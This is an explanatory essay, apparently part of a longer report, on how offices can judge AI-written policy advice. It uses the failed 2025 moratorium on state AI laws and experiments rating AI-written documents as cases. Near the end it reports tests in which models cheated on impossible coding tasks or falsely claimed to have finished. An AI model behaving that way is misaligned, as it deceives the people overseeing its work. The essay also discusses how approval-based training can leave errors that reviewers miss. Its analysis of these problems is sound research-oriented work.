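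Researchers could measure how quickly accuracy declines over longer horizons by asking a model the same kind of question for three months, one year and three years ahead. If accuracy fell slowly, an office could trust the longer forecasts a bit more. But a three-year forecast made today resolves in late 2029, and by then any model with a long track record will be obsolete. Offices will have to guess whether its successor is better at the same things.

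### The record of official estimates

Governments have relied on people's forecasts of policy effects for decades. US agencies estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them, and economists have sometimes checked those estimates afterward.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' cost estimates for 28 rules with later assessments. The agencies had overestimated total costs for 14 rules and underestimated them for three. For rules from the environmental and workplace safety agencies, estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed or per workplace made safer were often about right. The errors came largely from rules achieving less than agencies expected, partly because agencies misjudged what companies would have done anyway and partly because some companies did not comply. The agencies may therefore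 have overestimated the benefits as well.

Later reviews checked agencies' estimates of the ratio of benefits to costs. In 2005 the White House budget office reviewed 47 rules and found the estimates accurate for 11, too high for 22 and too low for 14. A year later Harrington reviewed 61 rules and found the errors more evenly split, with 16 estimates accurate, 21 too high and 24 too low. So he found little sign that agencies make their rules look better than they are, but in both reviews about three-quarters of the estimates were off by a wide margin.

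An AI wouldn't have to be very accurate to improve on that. A fair comparison would also be hard, because the reviewers could only study rules for which someone had collected data afterwards, and those may not be typical. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency published case studies of its own cost estimates. Some suggested it had overestimated costs, but it had too little information from the companies to be sure. The "actual" costs and benefits in such reviews are estimates too, since they depend on what would have happened without the rule.

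The two sources of error that Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson found also appear in the chip controls. Officials misjudged what Chinese labs could do with weaker chips, and many restricted chips reached China anyway. An agency can find out how many companies comply with a rule if it plans early. BIS is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027. The final rule could require data centres to report how much computing power they sell to Chinese companies, starting with figures for the months before the rule takes effect.

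## The proposed ban on state AI laws: judging political feasibility

Even a well-drafted, effective policy is of little use if nobody will adopt it, so advisers also judge whether proposals are *politically feasible*. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Suppose a language model wrote a memo a day later calling the moratorium "politically feasible". What happened next is unusually well documented, but the record still doesn't settle whether the memo was right.

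### From the House vote to 99 to 1

The House passed the moratorium on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, as part of President Trump's budget bill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems, with an exemption for criminal penalties. Republicans chose the budget bill because a bill of this kind needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, and Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, noted that the 53 Republicans would have needed at least seven Democrats. But under the Byrd Rule, the budget bill may contain only budgetary provisions, and an official called the parliamentarian advises the Senate on which provisions qualify.

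Many observers expected the moratorium to fail that test. The Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into ‘big, beautiful bill’ could be deleted* (2025) gave it "slim chances" and reported that Republican senator John Cornyn thought it "unlikely to make it". Even Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, told a reporter it was "not clear" that it would survive, as IAPP noted. In *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) saw only a few ways around the rule: every senator could decline to object, or Republicans could pressure, replace or overrule the parliamentarian. House Speaker Mike Johnson was more confident, and suggested on 4 June that the provision would stay in the bill, according to *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025).

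Cruz found a route that Weil had not listed. He made the ban a condition for receiving money from a $42.45 billion broadband programme, which linked it to the budget. The parliamentarian approved this version "in a surprise move", as Inside Global Tech put it on 23 June. The blog still called the ban's path to becoming law "far from certain", because a simple majority of senators could remove it. Vice President JD Vance also doubted that it would be in the final bill, according to IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*.

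On the last weekend of June, Cruz negotiated a compromise with the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including those protecting children and Tennessee's law against imitating musicians' voices. Andrews wrote in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the amended version had momentum. But on Monday night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium entirely. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

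The sceptics were right that the moratorium would fail but mostly wrong about how. They expected the parliamentarian to stop it, but she let it through. The 99 votes to remove the provision also overstate how many senators had opposed it all along, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once his deal had collapsed. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

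### Attempts since July 2025

Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that state lawmakers expected Congress to try again, and within five months it did. In November, Trump urged Congress to put a federal standard into the annual defence bill or pass it separately, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. On 2 December, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it but that Republicans were looking at other options, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

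Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president can't repeal state laws, so the order instead creates a task force to challenge them in court and restricts some federal funding for states that keep them, according to a summary in AGORA.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to turn its legislative framework into law by the end of the year. Some of the administration's advisers were "cautiously optimistic" about a bipartisan deal, the law firm Proskauer (2026) reported. Two proposals followed that offered federal safety rules in exchange for overriding state ones:

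- In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would override state laws for three years, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would also let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

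Neither has become law. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) correctly judged that Congress was unlikely to do much about AI before the midterm elections. Democrats then won both chambers. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a new AI law would have to survive Trump's veto. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives an early count of 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for Democrats. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if everyone votes, so they would need many Republicans. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

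### Was the memo right?

"Politically feasible" could mean that Congress would pass the moratorium by some date (the table uses the end of 2025), that it would probably pass if Republican leaders seriously tried, or just that passage was possible.

| When | It will pass by the end of 2025 | It would probably pass if leaders tried | Some path exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025: the House passes it | Open | Open | Yes |
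| 23 June: the parliamentarian has approved a new version | Open | Looks more likely | Yes |
| 29 June: Cruz and Blackburn have a deal | Open, if five years counts | Looks more likely still | Yes |
| 1 July: the Senate removes it | Almost certainly wrong | Disputed | Yes, in another bill |
| 31 December: no law has passed | Wrong | Disputed, after a second failure | Yes |
| December 2026: Democrats are about to take over Congress | Wrong | Disputed | Yes, but a narrow one |

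Only the prediction with a date can be clearly judged right or wrong. The claim that the ban has some path to passage has been true throughout, so it is nearly useless for judging feasibility. An AI asked for a path will usually find one, much as PolicyCast's simulated governments formed US-China coalitions once the prompt asked for partners from the opposing bloc.

Readers need "politically feasible" to mean different things. A state legislator deciding whether to spend a year on an AI bill needs the chance that Congress will override it by a certain date. A lobbyist deciding whether to pay for a campaign needs to know how much the campaign would improve that chance. Suppose a serious attempt has a 70% chance of success, and there is a 30% chance that anyone makes one. The moratorium then has a 21% chance of passing, assuming it can't pass otherwise, so the legislator could reasonably call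 it unlikely while the lobbyist calls it a good bet.

Even a prediction with a deadline needs careful wording. In June 2025 several forecasting sites had questions about the moratorium that would have resolved differently if the five-year compromise had become law. On Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), a moratorium of any length counted, including one tied to federal money. Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) required at least five years. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) was about the original ten, and its creator spent much of June explaining which penalties on states would amount to a ban. The creator said that $500 million per state was too small, while $40 billion might be enough. On another Manifold market,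 *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), a trader asked whether the rewritten version would count.

| Question | Likely answer if the compromise had become law |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open, any length | Yes |
| Metaculus, five years or more | Yes |
| Manifold, ten years | No |
| Manifold, "this provision" | Unclear |

### Theories of feasibility

Giandomenico Majone's *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975) defines a policy as feasible if it satisfies all the constraints on it. The political constraints come from its supporters' resources, limits on who can be made to bear its costs, and the institutions it must pass through.

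This approach makes feasibility easier to check, because a critic has to name the constraint that a proposal violates. Weil named the Byrd Rule, and any lawyer could examine his argument. The moratorium also ran into a constraint on the burdens it could impose, because it took power from states, and a majority of Republican governors objected. But a proposal's supporters can change it to fit the constraints. Weil may well have been right that the House version broke the rule, but nobody found out because Cruz replaced that version.

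Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), start with who is supposed to act. They ask whether a given agent can bring about an outcome in a given context, and they separate two kinds of constraint. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule some outcomes out completely. This gives a *binary* sense of feasibility, in which an outcome is either feasible or not. Soft constraints, such as institutions and culture, only make an outcome less likely, which gives a *scalar* sense that comes in degrees:

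feasibility = P(outcome | the agent tries, in this context)

The moratorium was feasible in the binary sense, as nearly every bill is, because no law of nature stops Congress from overriding state AI laws. The scalar sense is more informative, and failed attempts provide some evidence about it. Suppose one adviser thinks a serious attempt has a 70% chance of succeeding, another thinks it has a 20% chance, and an official initially considers them equally likely to be right. After one failure, the chance that the first adviser is right falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 27%. After a second independent failure, it falls to about 12%.

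This calculation depends on what counts as an attempt, and that depends on whose effort matters. Cruz tried hard in June 2025 and failed, which counts as an attempt if only his effort matters. But if everyone whose votes he needed had to try, the condition was never met, because Blackburn was one of them and she stopped trying. In that case the memo's claim was never tested. The defence-bill effort raises the same problem, since Republican leaders dropped it before any vote on the final text.

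Philosophers disagree about how unwillingness affects feasibility. David Estlund, in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), argued that people who can't bring themselves to do something may still be able to do it. On that view, a majority of senators could have kept the moratorium by voting for it. This may be the right standard for judging what senators owe the public, but an adviser who used it would call every bill feasible. Zofia Stemplowska, in *Feasibility* (2016), asks whether some incentive would lead people to try and succeed. In Blackburn's case, that means asking which exemptions would have kept her in the deal.

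Success may not show that a proposal was feasible, either. Nicholas Southwood and David Wiens argue in *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"* (2016) that people sometimes achieve by fluke what they had no real ability to achieve. If Blackburn had missed the vote because of a delayed flight and the moratorium had survived, they could still deny that it had been feasible. An adviser should not get much credit for predicting a client's lucky win, even though most officials would be happy to call the memo right.

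### Why the evidence stays thin

Much of the bargaining over a bill is private, so even an AI that reads every published document has no access to conversations such as that weekend's phone calls. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language" of the compromise, while Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Both accounts may be partly true, and no public record shows which mattered more.

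Legislators also sometimes vote for provisions they oppose. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the House bill, then said she "did not know" that it contained the moratorium and would have voted no, the Washington Examiner reported. The bill had passed by one vote. She was one of several Republicans who discovered provisions they opposed after voting, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). The House majority, which was the memo's best evidence on 23 May, was therefore weaker evidence than it looked.

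A published judgment about a proposal's chances can also affect the outcome. Supporters may stop working for a proposal if they read that it is hopeless, and opponents may organise if they read that it is about to pass. Vance said he didn't expect the moratorium to be in the final bill. That may have discouraged its supporters, or he may just have been describing what people in Washington already knew, and the outcome doesn't show which.

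In an invented example, an influential adviser publishes a probability p that a bill will pass, and opponents' reactions change the real chance to 0.6 − 0.5p. If the adviser publishes 60%, opponents are alarmed and the chance falls to 30%. If the adviser publishes 20%, they relax and it rises to 50%. A forecast of 40% would be accurate, because the real chance would also be 40%. Herbert Simon proved a general version of this in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954). An election forecaster can allow for voters' reactions as long as those reactions don't jump suddenly, but the forecaster has to know how people will react.

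A published forecast that encourages a bill's supporters can also look accurate because it influences the outcome. Suppose donors and legislators back bills they expect to pass, so that publishing a forecast of p makes the real chance 0.1 + 0.8p. An adviser who publishes 70% makes the chance 66%, and one who publishes 30% makes it 34%. Each forecast is nearly right, so over many bills both advisers would look well calibrated even though they disagree sharply. The effect could grow if many offices ask the same AI model the same question and act on its answer. An office can reduce it by recording a dated forecast and keeping it private until the outcome is known.

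Finally, people can blame almost any failure on poor execution. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Brett Guthrie, chair of the House committee behind the moratorium, had already said that members "didn't socialize" it enough among Republicans. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, blamed drafting flaws and procedural problems. A better-run attempt could still succeed under each explanation, so the memo's author could accept all three and still call the moratorium feasible.

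### Breaking the judgment into parts

The best way to address these problems is to replace the word "feasible" with smaller claims that someone can check. In *Political Feasibility and Policy Analysis* (1972), Arnold Meltsner similarly told analysts to list the people involved, what they want and believe, their resources, and where the decisions take place. A memo on the moratorium could have listed the rules the proposal had to satisfy, counted stated positions, described how similar proposals had fared, and given a dated forecast.

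The vote count would have helped by showing that the vote was close and that Blackburn's choice mattered a great deal, though it couldn't show what she would choose. By 23 June, Hawley and Ron Johnson had publicly opposed the moratorium and Blackburn had raised concerns about it. Those three and all 47 Democrats made 50 votes for removing it, one short of a majority. A tie would have left it in the bill unless Vance voted to remove it. If the compromise won Blackburn over, opponents would have needed two more Republicans.

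The House also had to vote a second time, and it passed the final budget bill by 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy. Greene had promised to oppose any version that contained the moratorium. If she alone had switched, the bill would still have passed by 217 to 215, but one more switch would have produced a tie and defeated it.

Similar proposals provide less guidance. The 2.5% base rate for federal AI bills is a poor guide because most of those bills never came close to a vote, whereas the moratorium was part of a budget bill that the president and his party badly wanted. Controversial policy provisions that one chamber had added to earlier budget bills would be a better comparison. Weil discusses two such proposals from 2021, a minimum wage increase and legal status for some immigrants, and the parliamentarian advised against both. Two cases are too few for a reliable rate, and neither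 had been rewritten in the way that got the moratorium past the parliamentarian.

A dated forecast can combine these parts. Suppose the memo had given the moratorium a 30% chance of getting past the parliamentarian, then a 50% chance of surviving the Senate vote, and then an 80% chance in the House. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance of clearing all three.

| Step | Forecast | What happened | Brier score |
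|---|---|---|---|
| The parliamentarian allows it | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| The Senate keeps it | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| The House accepts it | 80% | It never got that far | None |
| All three | 12% | No | 0.01 |

The overall forecast gets an excellent score even though its first step was badly wrong. The sceptics of May 2025 were likewise right for the wrong reason. Scoring each step reveals such errors, but this method cannot score the House forecast, which was conditional on a Senate vote that went the other way.

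Splitting a feasibility judgment into parts leaves out some of what a client wants. The parts describe a proposal as it stands, but good political advice often means finding a version that could pass. In late May, a careful list of obstacles to the House text would have missed the broadband condition, which turned out to be the moratorium's best chance. Scoring also rewards an adviser who predicts that every AI bill in Congress will fail, which doesn't help a client who wants to change the law.

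The method also needs someone to decide in advance what counts as success. Under the broad criteria of Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, a law that overrides only some state AI rules, or penalises states for having them, would count. At one point a small group of traders put the chance at 24%. For 2027, an office would have to decide whether a federal safety standard that replaces state laws counts as the same policy as a moratorium without a replacement, since some legislators would support one and oppose the other.

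### How well experts predict politics

The memo would be no easier to check if a human adviser had written it. But people have been judging political feasibility for much longer than AI has, so there is some evidence of how well they predict politics.

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of how accurately experts forecast political events. Over about two decades, he collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory, and those the media consulted most tended to be less accurate.

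Tetlock also recorded how experts responded when they were wrong. Some said that they had almost been right, that their prediction would come true later, or that an unforeseeable event had got in the way. Cruz's remark that his deal could have "passed easily" resembles the first excuse, and Scalise's search for "other places" resembles the second. Such excuses are sometimes correct, since Blackburn might have stayed in the deal and Congress might still override state laws. But Tetlock found that experts applied them unevenly, rarely admitting that a correct forecast had almost been wrong.

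Predicting negotiations may be especially hard. *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, 2007) compared 106 expert forecasts of eight real conflicts with 169 by novices. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. More experienced experts were no more accurate. The participants worked from written descriptions and did not know the people involved, roughly like an AI that reads about the Senate. An adviser who had worked with Blackburn for years might have done better.

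Later results were more encouraging. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and his colleagues found that some volunteers were consistently good and that brief training helped. The questions had deadlines and clear criteria, and most resolved within a year. The tournaments are good evidence that people can predict whether a bill will pass by December, but they didn't test whether anyone can tell which bills would have passed if their supporters had tried harder.

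Human advisers can call a senator's office and ask where the senator stands, which a language model usually can't do. In June 2025 a well-connected lobbyist might have heard that Blackburn was wavering before any newspaper reported it. But the client would have had to trust the lobbyist's account of a private conversation, and lobbyists have a reason to call campaigns winnable because they are paid to run them.

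## When no direct check exists: expert approval, track records and AI reviewers

When nobody can test a judgment directly, people usually ask an expert whether it looks right. The Senate staffer with the sample memo could show the memo's last claim, "This could pass the Senate", to a retired chief of staff and keep it if she finds it convincing. Several experiments have tested how AI-written policy documents fare in this kind of review.

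### Experts' ratings of AI-written documents

*The End of the Policy Analyst?* (Safaei, 2021) describes one of the earliest tests, carried out in Canada with GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The test used briefing notes, the short documents that civil servants write to help ministers decide. GPT-2 wrote some of the notes, people wrote others, and the rest were GPT-2 drafts that people had edited. Two panels of retired senior public servants graded the notes as a deputy minister might, and only one panel knew that an AI was involved. Safaei and Longo, who published the results in a journal in 2024, concluded that the AI's notes were not useful on their own but might supplement an analyst's work.

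Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, also found that its staff summarized public submissions better than an early AI system did. Reviewers who did not know AI was involved scored the staff's summaries at 81% and the AI's at 47%, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

Newer models have mostly done better. PARP (2024), the Polish Agency for Enterprise Development, prepared two versions of a report on how policy evaluation should respond to challenges such as digitalisation, and raters scored both without knowing which was the human team's. Olejniczak, Batorski and Pokorski (2025) edited the agency's book on the subject, *Generatywna AI w badaniach*. The scores in the table below come from Piraiee's blog post about it, *Can AI Write Better Reports Than Experts?* The comparison covers only one pair of documents, so a different topic or human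 team could have reversed the result.

Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026), in *Man vs. machine*, ran a larger survey experiment with people who use research on food policy. Between October 2023 and March 2024, 366 participants in 11 countries each read a blog post, written by either a researcher or ChatGPT-4, that summarised a study. The experimenters randomly told each participant, truthfully or not, that the post came from a person or an AI.

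In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), 16 American law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that contract law students might ask, then compared answers without knowing which came from AI systems. The researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure. *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (November 2026) reported a similar test on the data-handling plans that applicants for US health research grants write.

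| Documents | AI | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian briefing notes | GPT-2 | Two panels of retired officials | AI notes not useful on their own |
| Polish evaluation report | A model from 2024 or earlier | Blind raters | AI 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5, experts 3.8 to 4.1 |
| Research blogs | ChatGPT-4 | 366 research users | AI rated about 5% to 6% lower |
| Contract law answers | Several, including Google's NotebookLM | 16 law professors | AI preferred in 75% of 2,918 comparisons |
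| Data management plans | A GPT model and a Llama model | 21 participants | GPT rated above the human plans, Llama about the same |

The documents and raters differ too much for the table to measure progress precisely. But experts now often rate AI writing as highly as work by human specialists, and they can't reliably recognise it. Only three of the 21 participants in the last study identified the GPT plan as AI-written.

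All five experiments used expert opinion to measure quality. The law professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as potentially harmful to students, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. This suggests that the professors were not just rewarding good prose, although their judgments of harm are also opinions. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, says in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) that legal questions often have no right answer. The study therefore tested whether AI could meet the "latent professional standard" that lawyers apply to one another's arguments.

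### Persuasive messages with and without labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-written arguments persuade people less when a label identifies them. The experiment involved 1,601 Americans in July 2024 and used four messages written by GPT-4o, each on a different policy question, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The researchers chose questions on which few people have firm views and corrected any factual errors in the messages.

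Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, their views moved 9.74 points towards the message. Those who saw the AI label moved about one point less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more). The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

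In the journal version, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) report that 92% of participants believed the labels. Other experiments have found a penalty for text labeled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI instead of a person. The effect probably depends on the subject and on how the label describes the author.

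Every participant read a message, so the study can't separate the message's effect from any change caused by asking the same question twice. The participants were members of the public, and a Senate aide who has worked on AI bills for years would probably be swayed less. Even so, an office shouldn't assume that marking a memo "AI-written" will make its readers check it. One message was titled "College athletes should be paid salaries" (Stanford HAI, *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, 2025). GPT-4o could have argued the opposite just as fluently, and some readers would probably have shifted toward that view instead.

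### Why approval and correctness can part

Ratings of a document often reflect things other than its accuracy. Keenan and colleagues asked about ten qualities, including a catchy title, a suitable tone and clear recommendations, but not about accuracy. Participants who thought a person had written the AI's posts also gave those posts lower marks for visual presentation, although the researchers had made the layout identical. Their general impression of a post apparently affected how they rated its details.

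*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomised experiment at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Where the rules allowed reviewers to use language models, reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer and scored slightly higher for perceived quality, partly because of the extra length. The rules had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted. Among reviewers who were not supposed to use a language model, 22.5% said they had used one anyway, so an office that asks an expert for a second opinion may get another AI's opinion instead.

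Better models can also make reviewing harder. When New Zealand tested AI summaries of new laws, larger models generally wrote better drafts but made mistakes that were harder to catch, according to Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries*.

Training could have the same effect. Developers train models partly on human ratings, which reward answers that people approve of. In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, published a paper on how this affects research, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). It discusses plans to have AI agents do *alignment research*, which tries to ensure that AI systems behave as people intend. Its main concern is "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically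 flawed. If people rate such work wrongly, training on their ratings removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. A model's policy memos contain 20 errors, ten obvious and ten subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes each kind in the same proportion:

| | Before training | After training |
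|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 10 | 1 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 10 | 1.8 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 8.2 |

After the training, reviewers miss only 18% fewer errors, and their detection rate has dropped from 50% to 18%. Because they now find 82% fewer errors, they would reasonably conclude that the model has become much more reliable. The training still helped, but it becomes dangerous if the office responds to the cleaner memos by reviewing them less.

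### Carlsmith's three kinds of work

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith divides work by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate, which he calls "number-go-up", has a clear metric, such as a model's score on a test. In "normal science", people have to judge whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments and mathematics eventually correct many mistakes. In "conceptual research", which for him includes futurism, philosophy and some political debate, people can only think and argue about the work.

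The divisions depend on the evidence available when someone has to evaluate the work. A forecast for 2028 has a factual answer, but an official who must decide this month can't check it yet, so for that official it is conceptual. The evaluations of past minimum wages are closer to normal science, although economists can rarely run the experiments they want. The memo's feasibility claim is conceptual on almost any reading.

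Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual work, because they disagree about it so widely and for so long. But he aims to get AI work that is as good as the best human experts' work, which is a lower bar than finding the truth. Philosophers often agree that an argument is good even when they reject its conclusion. Political advisers may likewise agree that a memo names the right senators to worry about, even when they disagree about whether the bill would pass.

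He also distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A reader can evaluate a physics textbook by working through its claims, or by asking who wrote and reviewed it. Most evaluation mixes the two. For example, a detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. The same alibi would be weaker evidence if the suspect were far better at inventing stories.

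In the rating experiments, raters judged outputs. When an experienced lobbyist calls a bill feasible, the client also has evidence about the process behind that judgment, such as the lobbyist's past advice and what the lobbyist stands to lose by being wrong. A polished feasibility memo used to be evidence that someone had spent days on it, but an AI can write one in a minute. An office therefore needs other reasons to trust the process, or better ways to judge the output.

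### Trusting a track record

One proposal is to trust an AI on questions nobody can check if it has done well on questions people can check. AI forecasters already score well on questions that resolve within months. Carlsmith suggests testing whether such skill carries over to harder problems. For example, if people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that it could also handle level 3.

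For the memo's bill, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Question | Resolves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will a Senate committee vote on the bill by June 2027? | In about six months |
| 2 | Will the Senate pass it by the end of 2028? | In about two years |
| 3 | Would the Senate pass it if party leaders made it a priority? | Possibly never |

An office could score an AI on many bills at levels 1 and 2. But level 3 questions differ from level 2 questions in kind as well as difficulty. An AI that predicted failure for nearly every bill would score well at levels 1 and 2 without showing which bills a serious effort could rescue. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar objection for alignment. A model trained to predict the results of honesty tests learns about those tests, and if the tests measure honesty badly, anything built on them will too.

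Reintroduced bills could provide some evidence about level 3. If a bill fails and then returns two years later with a committee chair as its sponsor, the result roughly indicates whether a better sponsor would have helped, though much else will have changed by then. Members of Congress reintroduce many bills, so researchers could collect such cases and use them to test models whose training ended before the second attempt.

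A model's good record on ordinary questions may also be weak evidence of how it behaves when a question has no good answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Asking for a confident verdict on the Senate may be similar if the public evidence can't support one. An office could test for this by including questions that no one could answer from the documents provided and counting how often the model reports that it can't answer them.

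### Splitting a judgment into parts

Another proposal is to split the judgment into parts. For a memo on the moratorium, the staffer could have asked how many votes the bill needed, which senators had supported similar rules, and what would persuade the others. The first answer would take a minute to look up, and the second an afternoon. The third would still be a judgment, but a narrower one that someone who knows those senators could assess.

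Carlsmith doubts that splitting an evaluation into smaller tasks always works. He thinks a large team of untrained online workers would probably fail to evaluate new research in string theory, however finely someone divided the work. Bowkis and colleagues likewise expect that some parts will still require judgment and that experts will disagree about them. They think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

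Combining the parts can introduce a new error. If Democrats hold 55 seats in the new Senate, a bill they all support needs five Republican votes to reach 60. Suppose an AI identifies ten Republicans who might agree and correctly gives each a 70% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five agree is about 95%. If all ten follow the president's lead, they agree or refuse together, and the chance is 70%. A reviewer who checked the ten estimates one at a time could not tell which overall probability was right.

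Bowkis and colleagues consider this a central problem for safety research, where ten reassuring studies may all rest on one mistaken assumption. In policy, the reviewer can at least ask how the AI combined its estimates and what could change several of them at once.

Checking individual parts of a document can also make the whole look more reliable than it is. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (November 2026) examined 77,272 claims in 1,440 AI-written memos, or about 54 claims per memo. The sources refuted only 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, yet 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim. If the errors had been spread at random, roughly half the memos would have had one, so the errors were somewhat concentrated in particular memos, but a reader could not tell which ones without checking.

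Finally, the list of parts may be incomplete. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From laboratories to language models* cites Thomas Schelling's remark that even the best analyst can't list the things that would never occur to them. Cruz's broadband condition is an example.

### Asking other AIs to criticise it

Other AIs may think of what the first one missed. In a *debate*, one AI argues that the bill could pass, another argues that it couldn't, and a person decides which has the better case. The second AI might point out that the White House opposes new requirements, or that none of the ten Republicans has endorsed the bill. As with an AI's criticisms of a draft rule, the staffer can check each point separately.

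Carlsmith describes a way to test whether debate helps. Researchers take questions with known answers, have one AI argue for the true answer and another for the false one, and see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the true one. To test judgments of feasibility, they could use dated questions about bills that Congress has already settled, as long as neither the judge nor the models know the outcome. The persuasion experiment is a reason to insist on such a test, since people can find an argument convincing even when it is wrong.

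Adding more critics, like rerunning one model, helps little if they all miss the same flaws, and Bowkis and colleagues expect models with similar training to make similar mistakes. Suppose each critic catches 70% of serious flaws. If they miss different ones at random, five critics together catch more than 99%. But suppose no model can detect a quarter of the flaws, perhaps because they depend on private conversations among senators. Each critic could still catch 70% overall by finding 93% of the rest, yet five together would catch only 75%. If all five approved a flawed memo, a reader could mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

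Using models from different companies may help. Tech Policy Press' *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy interpretations* describes a study in which several commercial models analysed AI policies using the same rubrics. They gave different weight to various aspects, both on 91 model policies and on 883 further documents. The study could not separate the effect of training from ordinary variation between runs. Models that emphasise different things may still make the same mistake about how the Senate works.

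Critics can only find the problems they are asked to look for. *Sci2Pol* (2025) uses a language model to score policy briefs based on scientific papers. The criteria are depth, making only claims that the paper supports, readability, and practical recommendations tied to the evidence. These are sensible, and the second would catch many false statements, but a brief could score full marks and still recommend something that no legislature would pass. Such a grader, like the judge in the Zurich project's tournament, is most useful for deciding which documents a person should read.

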